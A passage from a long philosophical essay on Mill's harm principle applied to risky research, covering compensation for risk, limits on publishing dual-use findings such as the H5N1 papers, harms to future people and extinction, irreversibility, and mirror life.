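Even a perfectly calculated charge would not compensate the victims of a pandemic. At 100 million dollars a year, the government would need 100,000 years to save 10 trillion dollars. If it instead shared the money among 8 billion people, the fisherman would receive just over one cent a year. It is hard to believe that this would settle his claim if he caught the virus.

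The philosopher Richard Endörfer examines a similar case in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. Ten million people live under flight paths but never fly. Each has a lifetime chance of 1 in a million of being severely injured by falling aircraft parts, so about ten of them will be hurt. One of them, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses an arm. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for such an injury. The airlines could pay that sum to each victim, or they could pay everyone 50 cents beforehand and give the victims nothing more. Either plan costs about $5 million.

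The plans have the same expected value ex ante, so a risk-neutral person has no reason to reject the 50 cents. If the airlines offered a dollar, he would have a reason to prefer that plan. Yet telling Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents would be callous. Endörfer thinks this is a serious objection to the ex ante view.

Its defenders could answer that most people dislike risk and would rather have the larger payment if they are hurt. Endörfer replies that a somewhat larger payment in advance would still persuade them. The defenders could also say that everyone has a duty to help an injured man, whatever he received earlier. If that duty requires only a lift to the hospital, Endörfer thinks they are still callous towards Jeb. If it requires the full 500,000 dollars, ex post contractualists would also permit the flights, since they came with that much help. The defenders' view would then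 lose its main advantage over ex post contractualism, which is that it forbids less.

The defenders might also reply that Jeb could spend his 50 cents on an insurance policy that pays 500,000 dollars. In a well-functioning market, the two plans would then leave him equally well off. This reply does not help with a pandemic, because no insurer could pay everyone's claims at once.

Endörfer prefers the ex post view, which counts the full burden on whoever will foreseeably be hurt. On that view, enough compensation for the victims can make an otherwise impermissible risk permissible, including the risk from the flights. But he thinks payment cannot justify some conduct, such as pointing a revolver with five bullets in its six chambers at a stranger's legs and pulling the trigger. People can reject such conduct for what it is, and Endörfer says the same of unfair and discriminatory conduct. This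 matters for research charges because estimates of the value of a statistical life usually rise with income. A government that used a lower figure for poor countries would charge less for endangering the fisherman than for endangering a banker.

Compensation may also cost too much, in which case the people who would have to pay can object as well, and Endörfer tends to favour a ban. No one can compensate the dead. If an activity will foreseeably kill people, he would allow it only when a ban would impose a comparable loss on more people. Ambulances may speed through traffic if this saves two lives for each one it takes, but not to deliver medicine for a cold. A research programme almost certain to start a deadly pandemic would therefore have to save more lives than it took, however much compensation its funders paid.

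Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable only when the probability that at least one person will suffer it is close to one. When the probability is lower, he says, even ex post contractualists might discount the harm by its improbability, and they disagree about how to do so. The imaginary laboratory falls in this range, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm that nobody could compensate. Endörfer's argument, which is about routine risks such as air travel, gives the fisherman a strong claim to compensation if he is ever hurt, but it does not determine whether the laboratory may take its risk.

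The charge could do more for the fisherman if the government spent it on protection. Farquhar and colleagues would allow some of the money to pay for biosafety and biosecurity preparations. If those preparations included vaccines and disease monitoring in his country, they might reduce his chance of dying in a natural pandemic by more than the laboratory increased his chance of dying in an artificial one. But a government that collects the charge at home has little reason to spend it in his country.

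## May research be limited because other people could misuse its results?

A laboratory's work could endanger the fisherman even if nothing escapes from it. If virologists publish a method for making a dangerous virus spread more easily, somebody else could use it to start a pandemic on purpose. The same paper might also help health officials recognise when a natural virus is becoming more dangerous. Research whose results can be used in both beneficial and seriously harmful ways is called dual-use research.

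A laboratory is responsible for its own leaks, but an attack using its results would be the attacker's choice. The virologists may have worked safely and hoped that nobody would misuse their results. Mill's harm principle could mean that society can restrict only people who cause harm, or that it can restrict anyone if doing so would prevent harm. Mill left this unclear, and the answer determines whether the principle lets a government restrict the virologists.

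### Causing harm and preventing it

Mill allows society to use power over people "to prevent harm to others", which could include harm that a third person would do. But a few lines later he writes that the conduct society interferes with must be "calculated to produce evil to some one else", where "calculated" probably means "likely". The philosopher D. G. Brown argued in 1972 that Mill would let society interfere only with conduct that itself causes harm. David Lyons replied in 1979 that Mill would allow interference with any conduct if this prevented harm. Lyons's reading easily explains why Mill would compel people to testify in court or save a life. Forcing a bystander to help a drowning stranger would prevent a death, even though the bystander did not push the stranger into the river.

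These readings resemble the two principles that Duff and Marshall use to explain drink-driving limits. The difference between them matters more here because a published method, unlike drunk driving, can kill only if another person decides to use it.

In 2024 Mark Tunick defended a strict version of Brown's reading, under which society may restrict only the proximate cause of a harm. A person's conduct is not the proximate cause if someone else's free choice comes between it and the harm. Tunick relies partly on Mill's opposition to the Contagious Diseases Acts of 1866 and 1869, which restricted prostitutes to limit the spread of sexually transmitted disease. Mill told a Royal Commission that the clients, not the women, passed infections on to innocent people. On Tunick's reading, the virologist is in the same position as the prostitute, so the state could punish a terrorist who used her paper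 but could not stop her from publishing it.

Saunders replies in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* that Mill objected to singling out the women. Mill told the commission that if the authorities examined the women, they should examine the men too. He would hardly have said this if he thought only the men were open to interference. He had other reasons for preferring to target the men, such as his belief that the examinations degraded women more. Saunders also cites an 1868 letter about receivers of stolen goods, who need not steal anything themselves. Mill called for greater efforts against them because there could be no professional thieves without them.

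This evidence counts against Tunick, but it does not prove Lyons right. As Saunders points out, it also fits an intermediate reading, which allows society to restrict anyone whose conduct is part of the chain of events that leads to harm. This includes the receiver, and also a virologist whose paper a terrorist follows. Suppose a government feared an attack and wanted to make other virologists, who had published nothing dangerous, spend a year developing a vaccine. Lyons's reading could support this, but the intermediate reading could not, because those virologists had not contributed to the danger.

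On either of these broader readings, the harm principle does not automatically protect the virologist's paper. It does not automatically protect a chemistry textbook or a street map either, since criminals use both. Mill needed a way to decide which contributions to other people's crimes society should restrict, and he discussed several examples.

### Corn dealers, tyrants and poisons

Mill thought that a newspaper should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that society may punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The mob may attack before anyone has time to think or reply. A scientific journal is more like the newspaper, because its readers are scattered and in no hurry. But time makes an opinion less dangerous only because readers may think again or hear a good answer. A method for making a virus can be dangerous without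 persuading anyone. A terrorist who already wants to kill people can study it for years, and a published reply will not stop it from working.

Mill also discussed killing tyrants, after the British government prosecuted people in 1858 for circulating the doctrine that it was lawful. He thought people should be completely free to defend the doctrine as a matter of ethical conviction. He thought society could punish someone for instigating a killing, but only if "an overt act has followed" and the act was probably connected to the instigation. Tunick thinks that Mill held only the killer responsible, but Saunders points out that this rule allows society to punish the instigator too.

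The rule would protect the virologist, because she has not urged anyone to do anything. But it was designed for political argument and is a poor guide to dangerous methods, since a government that waited for an overt act might not intervene until a pandemic had begun.

The sale of poisons is a closer comparison, because a poison gives a murderer the means to kill but not the motive. Mill would let the state ban poisons if people bought them only to commit murder. But poisons also have useful purposes, so he thought a ban would wrong honest buyers. He also opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because this would always add expense and sometimes make the poison impossible to get.

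Mill preferred warning labels and a register. The seller would write down the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and the type and quantity of poison, and would ask what it was for. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. Honest people could still buy poison with little trouble, but a murderer would find it much harder to avoid detection.

A similar rule for research would let journals publish the general result and give the full method only to scientists who identified themselves and explained why they needed it. But scientists can copy a method, unlike arsenic, and send it to anyone, so a record of the first recipients would help only if they kept the method secret. Fear of detection would also do little to deter an attacker who expected to die. When the US government considered such a scheme in 2012, no agency was willing to run it.

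### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but Evans and colleagues report that 52 per cent of the 854 human cases known by 2016 were fatal. People had caught the virus from birds, and scientists worried that it might start to spread from person to person. In 2011 Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, like Fouchier's, made a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets. The altered strains were not especially deadly to the ferrets, but the results suggested that H5N1 could become contagious among people.

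Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that others could misuse, to review both papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board had no legal authority over publication. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It worried mainly about deliberate misuse, but also about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the experiments. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes the board as asking whether malevolent people or governments could use the knowledge to cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918.

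The NIH, which had funded the research, announced the board's advice that December in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The board said the journals could publish the general conclusions but should leave out the methods and other details that would help someone repeat the work to do harm. It also wanted the authors to say more about the possible benefits and their safety measures. People involved called the recommendation a first, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

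This was a request, and the journals were free to refuse. Mill's harm principle allows anyone to try to persuade another person, so asking an editor to leave something out needs no special justification. But the government also paid for the research, and a scientist who hoped for another grant might not have felt free to ignore its request.

In the debate that followed, about 40 flu researchers began a year-long moratorium (*Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?*). At the end of a February 2012 meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication in a letter. The US government then asked the board to look at revised versions of the papers.

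In March the board reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further review and revision. According to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012), the board had considered clearer manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease and security information.

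Most members had come to think the research less dangerous than it first seemed, but they also had a practical reason for changing their advice. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that Ken Berns, a board member, said there was no good international system for sending the missing details to people who needed them, and that no agency was willing to take on the job. *The Scientist* reported that the director of the NIH and the US health secretary accepted the board's new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

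The reversal did not settle whether a government may keep such methods secret. The lack of an agency to control the details mattered only if they were too dangerous to publish, and in that case it was a reason to create one.

### Freedom of inquiry

Some opponents of censorship value scientific knowledge for its own sake. As Evans and colleagues explain, they argue that science advances best when researchers can choose their own questions and publish what they find. They say outside control makes scientists repeat one another's work, draws them away from the most promising questions and makes it harder to build on earlier results.

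Others value knowledge mainly because it improves people's health and welfare, and believe these benefits outweigh the danger of misuse. The research ethicist David Resnik adds that a power to censor, even if never used, may scare researchers away from valuable subjects, much as Edwards says of criminal law.

These are good reasons to protect research, but they do not show that publication is always worth the risk. Evans and colleagues imagine a laboratory that finds an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. Publishing the method could kill far more people than it helped.

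Stich also rejects an unlimited right to inquire. A researcher with a sincere interest in the marital behaviour of professors may not observe Stich in his bedroom without his consent, and nobody may give plutonium to small children to study its effects. These examples show that researchers may not wrong people during their experiments, but not that society may suppress a discovery made harmlessly, which critics of dual-use research sometimes want.

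Stich finds a qualified right more plausible. It would protect inquiry until the harm it causes exceeds the benefit by some fixed amount. If that amount were 1,000 expected deaths, a paper expected to cause 50 more deaths than it prevented would be protected, but one expected to cause 100,000 more would not. Scientists would have some protection from officials who thought their research would do slightly more harm than good. However, the right includes no method for setting the threshold, and it depends on estimates of misuse that may be no better than guesses.

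Mill's defence of free discussion gives another reason for openness. He argued that people who silence an opinion assume they cannot be wrong, and may deprive everyone of a truth. This argument is much weaker when officials suppress a method because they believe it works. But they could still be wrong about how dangerous or useful it is, and outside experts can't easily correct them without seeing it.

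### Knowledge that might be misused

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Hoffman criticised the view that scientists should be free to inquire only if their discoveries do not harm humanity. *The Moral Responsibility of the Scientist* defends that view, but concedes to Hoffman that nobody can be certain of an inquiry's outcome beforehand. Stich thinks this uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prevent dangerous discoveries.

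Some critics of recombinant DNA research feared that a future tyrant would use genetic engineering to create a class of people who would willingly do society's dirty and dangerous work. They wanted to restrict the research before anyone learned how to do this. Stich answers that their argument requires a principle against all research that might produce knowledge that could be disastrously misused, and that it is hard to think of any area of science that could not produce such knowledge. The principle would therefore stop nearly all research.

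He thinks that restricting only the research most likely to produce such knowledge does not solve the problem, because nobody can reliably identify that research. Scientists learned to recombine DNA with the help of restriction enzymes, which other researchers had studied without this use in mind. Until then, most biologists had considered these enzymes rather dull. A government that wanted to prevent the discovery of recombinant DNA would have had to stop much of molecular biology.

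Stich would rather prevent the misuse of a discovery than the discovery itself. He points out that people have long known how to breed animals but have not bred one another like dairy cattle. He also finds it odd to believe that institutions are too weak to prevent monstrous uses of knowledge but strong enough to enforce a ban on acquiring it.

His argument is strongest against the fear of a society that breeds its own workers, because many people would have to cooperate over many years to create one. But a small group might be able to release a virus even if everyone else disapproved. It could also be easier to supervise a few specialised laboratories than everyone who might read their papers, so a critic can consistently trust the government to supervise the laboratories but not the readers.

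Some dangerous results can be foreseen. Kawaoka and Fouchier were investigating whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, so a reviewer could have seen before the experiments began that a positive result might be misused. Stich's objection succeeds against a general ban on research that might produce dangerous knowledge, but is much weaker against limits on experiments like these.

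### How likely is catastrophic misuse?

Another reason to reject such limits is that the danger may be exaggerated. In *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* (2017), Søren Holm argues that bioethicists have made much the same argument about one technology after another. They say that evil people want to cause mass destruction, and that the new technology will make it cheaper and easier to create a dangerous pathogen in secret. They conclude that an attack is likely.

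Holm accepts that such people exist but doubts that the technology makes an attack likely. The lone attacker in these scenarios has to make a new pathogen in a suburban garage, grow enough of it and spread it, without falling ill or arousing suspicion. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass casualties with anthrax in 1993, but the attempt failed so completely that the police learned of it only after the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

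Holm uses "catastrophic" for an event that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. An attack that killed a million people would be by far the worst terrorist attack in history, but about 800 times too small to count as catastrophic. He expects governments would respond to such an attack with severe controls, making a larger one much less likely. A catastrophe would therefore probably have to happen without a smaller attack before it. He also worries that people use the threat to justify intrusive surveillance and draconian laws, since almost any restriction looks worthwhile if the alternative is extinction.

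This is a useful warning against treating an imaginable attack as a probable one. The argument about smaller attacks is less convincing for a contagious virus. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, so an attacker must expose each victim to it. If a contagious virus spread well enough, most victims would catch it from other infected people, and the first successful attack could also be the largest. Terrorists may also find it easier to work with pathogens than they did in 1993. Evans and colleagues say the economic and technical barriers to biological work are falling.

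There is some evidence that published research can interest terrorists in biological weapons. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the Meselson Center at the research organisation RAND, reports that al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax programme after reading Western biomedical publications. The group built a rudimentary laboratory but never carried out an anthrax attack. The example supports both sides of the debate over limiting research, because the publications encouraged the group but were not enough for it to succeed.

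A danger can justify restricting a paper without being catastrophic in Holm's sense. If publishing a method added a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that killed a million people, the expected harm would be 1,000 deaths. Under Feinberg's rule, that harm could outweigh the benefit of publishing a paper with little medical value. But nobody has a record of such attacks from which to calculate the probability, so the officials who estimate it will have a lot of freedom to exaggerate.

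### Limiting the censor

Evans and colleagues accept that governments may sometimes censor dual-use research, and do not want to leave the decision to scientists and publishers. Scientists often lack the secret intelligence they would need to judge the danger, and their careers depend on publishing. In 2005 the advisory board unanimously supported publishing a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus. The editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

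Governments have bad incentives too. If someone misuses a paper, people blame the officials who allowed its publication, but officials who protect useful research seldom get credit for a cure that arrives years later. Officials therefore tend to overestimate the danger and underestimate the benefit. Authoritarian governments also routinely excuse censorship by calling their critics' speech dangerous.

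Evans and colleagues borrow several safeguards from the theory and law of free speech. One is the separation of powers, which would make the censor independent of politicians and the agencies that pay for research. The American advisory board did not meet this standard, because the NIH funded the flu experiments and could also influence who sat on the board. In 2014 the NIH dismissed the board's remaining original members as concern about laboratory accidents was growing. A funder may be too lenient towards work it has paid for, so independence would protect the public as well as the scientists.

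Another safeguard is strict scrutiny, the test that American courts apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must have a compelling purpose, the restriction must be narrowly tailored to it, and no less restrictive measure may be available. A rule against publishing the bird flu methods might have met the first two conditions, since preventing a pandemic is a compelling purpose and the journals could still have printed the conclusions. To meet the third, officials would have had to show that sharing the methods only with approved scientists could not protect the public. They could not have met it just by saying that no agency wanted to manage the sharing.

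Secrecy can also be temporary. When scientists found a new form of botulinum toxin that no known antitoxin seemed able to neutralise, they agreed to withhold its genetic sequence. They published it in June 2015, after an existing antitoxin proved effective. Withholding results until a defence exists restricts speech much less than a permanent ban, but it would have worked for the bird flu papers only if somebody could say what defence would be good enough.

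Evans and colleagues also use an argument that Scanlon made in 1972 and later modified. Scanlon thought that a liberal government could ban instructions for making bombs from household materials but not a pamphlet in favour of revolution, even if both were equally likely to lead to violence. People who want to govern themselves have good reason to insist on judging political arguments for themselves, but they can let the government restrict instructions for killing people without giving up that independence. Such a ban is more like a restriction on dangerous goods, such as Mill's poison register.

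On this view, a government could restrict a method for starting a pandemic but could not suppress climate research because its findings were politically inconvenient. This rules out many bad reasons for censorship, but it does not settle a case like the bird flu papers. Both sides agreed that a pandemic would be terrible but disagreed about whether publication would make one more likely or help prevent one. Bomb instructions have few benefits to weigh against their danger, but virologists said their methods could help people watch for dangerous strains. Officials would still have to weigh such benefits against the danger, and strict scrutiny would probably do more than Scanlon's argument to stop them from doing so badly.

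### Doing an experiment and publishing it

A ban on publication can reduce the danger that someone else will misuse the method or have an accident while repeating it, but it does not make the original experiment safer for people living near the laboratory. A ban on the experiment also removes the risk of a leak, but it prevents scientists from learning anything useful from the work. The bird flu dispute began with concern about misuse. Critics later turned to the risk of accidents, which was one reason the government paused funding in 2014.

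Mill's principles conflict on whether to restrict the experiment or its publication. He gives publication almost as much protection as thought, so a liberal might prefer to restrict the experiment, which is conduct. But leaving a method out of a paper can hinder science much less than preventing the experiment, because officials and approved scientists can still use the result. If the laboratory is safe and the only serious danger is misuse, a limit on publication is the smaller restriction.

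It is also the harder one to enforce. By the time someone proposes to censor a paper, the researchers know the method, and their students, reviewers and editors may know it too. Any of them could put it online. Two teams had independently made H5N1 spread between ferrets, so suppressing one paper would not have kept the discovery secret for long. Evans and colleagues reply that even partly effective censorship can be justified if a method might kill billions of people. That is true only if the censorship gives people time to prepare or keeps the method from some of those who would use it.

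Governments can better keep research secret by controlling where it takes place. Evans and colleagues suggest confining the most dangerous work to a few laboratories, or even one, and note that scientists have done productive research in secret before. Fewer laboratories would also mean fewer places where an accident could happen. But secrecy also has drawbacks. Critics blame the classification of nuclear research for holding back civilian nuclear power, because only people working on national security and firms rich enough to get clearance could see the research.

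The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* asks researchers to assess the danger of their results before, during and after a project. Most projects would go ahead without restrictions. Riskier ones could continue with limits on what the researchers publish, and in rare cases the organisation would stop the work. RAND designed the process for its own studies, not for laboratory experiments. The process relies heavily on researchers to report the danger honestly, though an independent group can review their answers.

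Repeated review is a sensible response to Stich's point about unpredictable discoveries. A government could stop an experiment at the start if its main product would be a dangerous method and a safer study could provide most of the benefit. If the danger appeared only later, the government could ask an independent body to delay publication of the method while health officials prepared a defence. Under Mill's intermediate reading, the virologist's contribution to a possible attack would make her work a matter for society. The government would still have to show that its restriction was likely to keep the method from an attacker, not just from her colleagues.

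## Does the principle cover irreversible loss and people not yet born?

Any estimate of a laboratory's danger depends on whose deaths officials count. If they count only people alive today, an experiment with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone has an expected toll of 800 deaths. But an accident could also hurt people born centuries from now, or prevent anyone from being born. Mill allows coercion to prevent harm to "others" and does not say whether those others must already exist.

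In *El Principio de Daño*, the Spanish translation of his paper on the harm principle, Holtug (2002) sets this question aside as notoriously difficult. He mentions an argument by the philosopher Michael Bayles that the principle does not apply to merely possible people, because nobody can identify them or harm them. Holtug has tried to refute both reasons elsewhere. The first is weak, because nobody can identify the future victims of a leak in advance even when they are all already alive, but the second is much harder to answer.

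### A policy that changes who is born

Derek Parfit explored what philosophers call the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if a couple had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Even small changes can alter when people conceive, and so who comes to exist (Wikipedia, *Non-identity problem*).

Suppose a government is deciding whether to fund research on soil microbes. The research would raise harvests for generations, but the altered microbes would slowly build up a toxin that would start killing people in 200 years. Scientists would also move to new cities for the work and meet different partners there, and the larger harvests would change when farmers could afford to have children. Different children would therefore be born, and they would go on to have children of their own. After 200 years,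 nobody living in the country would have existed without the research.

One of these people, Anna, has a happy life until the toxin kills her at 60. If the government had refused the money, other people would have lived instead, typically to 80. The research did not make Anna worse off, because without it she would never have lived. The same is true of everyone else the toxin kills. If harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the research harms none of them.

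Most people still feel that the deaths count against the research. Gardner (2014) points out that a solution only has to explain why there is a moral reason against such a choice, related to the well-being of people like Anna. It need not show that the choice is wrong all things considered. Explaining that reason would be enough for the harm principle too, since harm to others is only the first condition for interference.

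The non-identity problem does not affect a leak that might happen next year, because nearly everyone it would kill is already alive. It may not excuse delayed accidents either. Suppose a laboratory stores a virus, and 200 years later the freezer fails and the virus kills Anna, who would never have been born if the virus had not been stored. Storing the virus did not make her worse off, but the freezer's failure did, since she would have lived longer if it had kept working. If Mill is read as allowing society to restrict any conduct to prevent harm, a government could ban the storage to prevent such failures. A critic could object that preventing a harm ought to leave somebody better off, and this ban would not, because Anna would not exist.

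### Other ways to count harm

One reply is to ask whether Anna's life is good enough, rather than compare it with the alternative. Mill came close to this in chapter V of *On Liberty*, where he calls it a crime against a child to bring it into existence without "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence". On such a threshold view, a research policy harms future people if it causes them to live below a decent standard, even if they would not otherwise have lived.

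A threshold test counts a policy that leaves people starving as harmful, but probably not one that leaves Anna with 60 good years. If the threshold is high enough to include her, it also implies that many parents in poor countries harm their children by having them. And a threshold cannot be the only test of harm, because a thief who robs a millionaire harms him even if he remains very comfortable.

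Another reply is that some conditions, such as a fatal illness, are harms in themselves, whatever the alternative would have been. On this view, the toxin harms Anna because it poisons her. This fits the case better than the threshold does, but it makes the size of the harm hard to state. Dying at 60 seems bad largely because she could have lived to 80, and we can make that comparison only if we imagine her existing without the toxin.

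In a 1974 essay on the rights of animals and unborn generations, Feinberg compared future people to shadowy figures in the distance. He argued that we must not throw bombs in their direction, even if we don't know who or how many they are, because we know they are human. Once they exist, they will have interests in health and safety that our conduct can damage. This answers Bayles's point about identification, but it does not help Anna, because Feinberg later accepted that conduct which also brings a person into existence harms that person only if the life is so bad that never existing would have been preferable.

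### When nobody is left to harm

All these replies concern people who will exist at some time. Extinction is different because the people whose births it prevents never exist, so they have no illness, no unmet threshold and no damaged interests. If an experiment killed everyone, it would harm 8 billion people. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, it would also prevent 130 billion births over the next thousand years, but none of those lost births counts as a harm under a principle that requires a harmed person.

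Feinberg thought that if everyone freely decided to have no more children, the end of the species would be a tragedy but would violate nobody's rights.

Parfit believed that the loss of humanity's future would matter enormously. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit saw a much greater difference between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and humanity might then last for a very long time. With today's population of 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people, so someone who counts only deaths would consider the second about 1 per cent worse.

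Adding impersonal value helps explain a difference as large as Parfit's. One outcome can then be better than another even if it is better for no particular person. This also solves Anna's case, since a world in which people live to 80 is better than one in which different people die at 60. But impersonal views that add up well-being imply what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. According to *Nonidentity problem*, some philosophers think that almost every credible theory of population ethics implies some form of this conclusion.

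A more immediate worry for liberals is that a government allowed to coerce people to prevent the loss of possible lives could forbid contraception or make couples have children. The harm principle can avoid this because Mill first asks whether conduct threatens other people's interests, and only then whether interference would promote the general welfare. Impersonal value could count only at the second step. The state then couldn't consider the missing child when a couple decide not to have one, because their decision threatens nobody. But an experiment that could end humanity always threatens people now alive, so the state could consider everything that would be lost.

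Perhaps the second step is unnecessary, because 8 billion deaths are reason enough to prevent extinction. Some recent contractualists defend a similar view. On Scanlon's method, someone who never exists has no objection. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) that causing extinction would be wrong only because of its effects on people who existed, such as pain, early death and the distress of knowing that humanity had no future. Emma Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) extends the doubt to people who will exist. A precaution taken today usually improves each future person's prospects very slightly, so each has only a weak claim to it, and contractualists who refuse to add up weak claims cannot favour the precaution just because many people have them.

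Harm to living people justifies interference in principle, but counting only that harm can change the decision in a close case. Suppose an experiment is expected to save 1,000 lives by producing a vaccine and to cause 800 deaths through a small risk of extinction. Legislators who count only living people would allow it. If they also counted the births that extinction would prevent over the next thousand years, they would add 13,000 lives to the expected loss and stop the experiment. The vaccine would lead to far fewer additional births in the distant future, because a population that loses a million people to disease usually recovers.

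The result depends heavily on how long humanity would otherwise last. If legislators assume a million years instead of a thousand, the 13,000 missing lives become 13 million, and hardly any research with a conceivable link to extinction could pass. Counting future people therefore makes it more important to have good evidence about the probability of extinction. It also gives critics of research, and researchers who promise to prevent extinction, more reason to exaggerate.

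### Decisions that nobody can undo

Human extinction is irreversible, but so are many smaller losses, such as the disappearance of a species or the permanent arrival of a new disease. Irreversibility matters even apart from its effect on people not yet born, because making a decision that nobody can undo means giving up the chance to act on what people learn later.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed irreversible loss in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains their idea with a forest that a government can preserve or turn into farmland. If the government preserves the forest now, it can still clear it later, but clearing it is irreversible. When the value of the farmland is known and the value of the forest is not, waiting has an extra benefit, because the government may find out what the forest is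 worth before it decides.

The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose an experiment would release a new organism that would save 20,000 lives in the next ten years and 100,000 after that. There is a 1 in 10 chance that it would eventually spread out of control and kill a million people. The government could instead spend those ten years on tests that would show for certain whether the organism was dangerous, and release it only if it was not.

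| Choice | Calculation | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never release it | | 0 |
| Release it now | 20,000 + 100,000 − (0.1 × 1,000,000) | 20,000 |
| Test for ten years, then decide | 0.9 × 100,000 | 90,000 |

An official who compared only the first two choices would release the organism at once. Waiting gives up the 20,000 lives that the organism would save in the first ten years, but it avoids the disaster and saves 70,000 more lives in expectation than releasing the organism now. This gain is the quasi-option value. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, so anyone who weighs expected harms against expected benefits, as Feinberg's rule can require, has to count it. Even if the tests missed half of all dangerous organisms, waiting would save an expected 45,000 lives, more than twice as many as releasing the organism now.

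Delay is pointless if nobody learns from it. If the tests could not tell a safe organism from a dangerous one, the government would face the same 1 in 10 chance after ten years and would have lost 20,000 lives. Delay is also unnecessary if people can easily undo the decision. A laboratory that could recall the organism at the first sign of trouble might learn more, and sooner, by releasing it.

Delay can also cause irreversible loss. If an epidemic were under way and the organism would save 100,000 lives in the first ten years, the expected number of lives saved would be 100,000 with immediate release and 90,000 with waiting. Deaths during the tests would be as irreversible as deaths from an accident. The OECD makes a similar point about climate change. Governments that postpone action avoid spending money they can't recover, but the warming in the meantime may also be irreversible.

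Option value is sometimes small in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica which found that option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. It is likely to matter more when the possible loss is enormous and researchers can realistically learn about it first.

For a liberal, a pause has another advantage over a ban, because the government can lift it. But a pause can easily become permanent if nobody funds the tests, and by then the researchers who would have benefited from the results may have moved to other work.

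### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Known organisms almost always use only one form of each. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

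In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), a report on a September 2025 workshop, summarises their reasons. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise or fight the bacteria, and the predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect them. Mirror bacteria that escaped could therefore cause fatal infections and spread through the environment with little to stop them. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that existing antibiotics might not work either.

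In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two projects intended to "design, construct, and safely deploy" such cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who signed the warning, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that everyone needed to agree on how to proceed because an accident could devastate the world.

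Other experts are much less worried. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, quotes one who does not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making a mirror organism. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, says a mirror bacterium would need an entire parallel biochemistry, and that nobody knows whether it could survive outside controlled conditions. Participants in the National Academies workshop also disagreed about the danger. Some thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a mirror organism, and others said evidence was lacking on how one would compete with ordinary life.

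The first of these objections is about timing. If mirror bacteria are decades away, researchers lose little by not trying to make them now, and they gain time to study the danger. The second objection, if correct, could greatly lower the probability of a catastrophe, but the only direct way to test it is to make a mirror bacterium, a step that may be irreversible. Researchers can still learn something by testing how animals' immune systems respond to separate mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, as workshop participants suggested.

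The benefits can also be separated from the organism. Mirror versions of some proteins last longer in the body than ordinary ones, so they could make better drugs, and studying them doesn't require a living mirror cell. Most of the dispute is therefore about where to stop. One speaker at the workshop suggested drawing the line at the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that makes a cell's proteins, because it might open a path to an organism that copies itself. Stopping there would protect people earlier, but it could also deprive chemists of a useful way to make long mirror proteins. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that the foundation's adviser Gérard Escher argued at a panel that year for clear, narrow red lines rather than sweeping rules that try to anticipate every danger.

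In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, though Ireland knew of no group trying to build it. Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (July 2026) that governments had not yet set out policy responses. In November, British researchers proposed a way to detect mirror organisms using twisted light. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that they had not tested it and that they described the threat as unlikely but severe.

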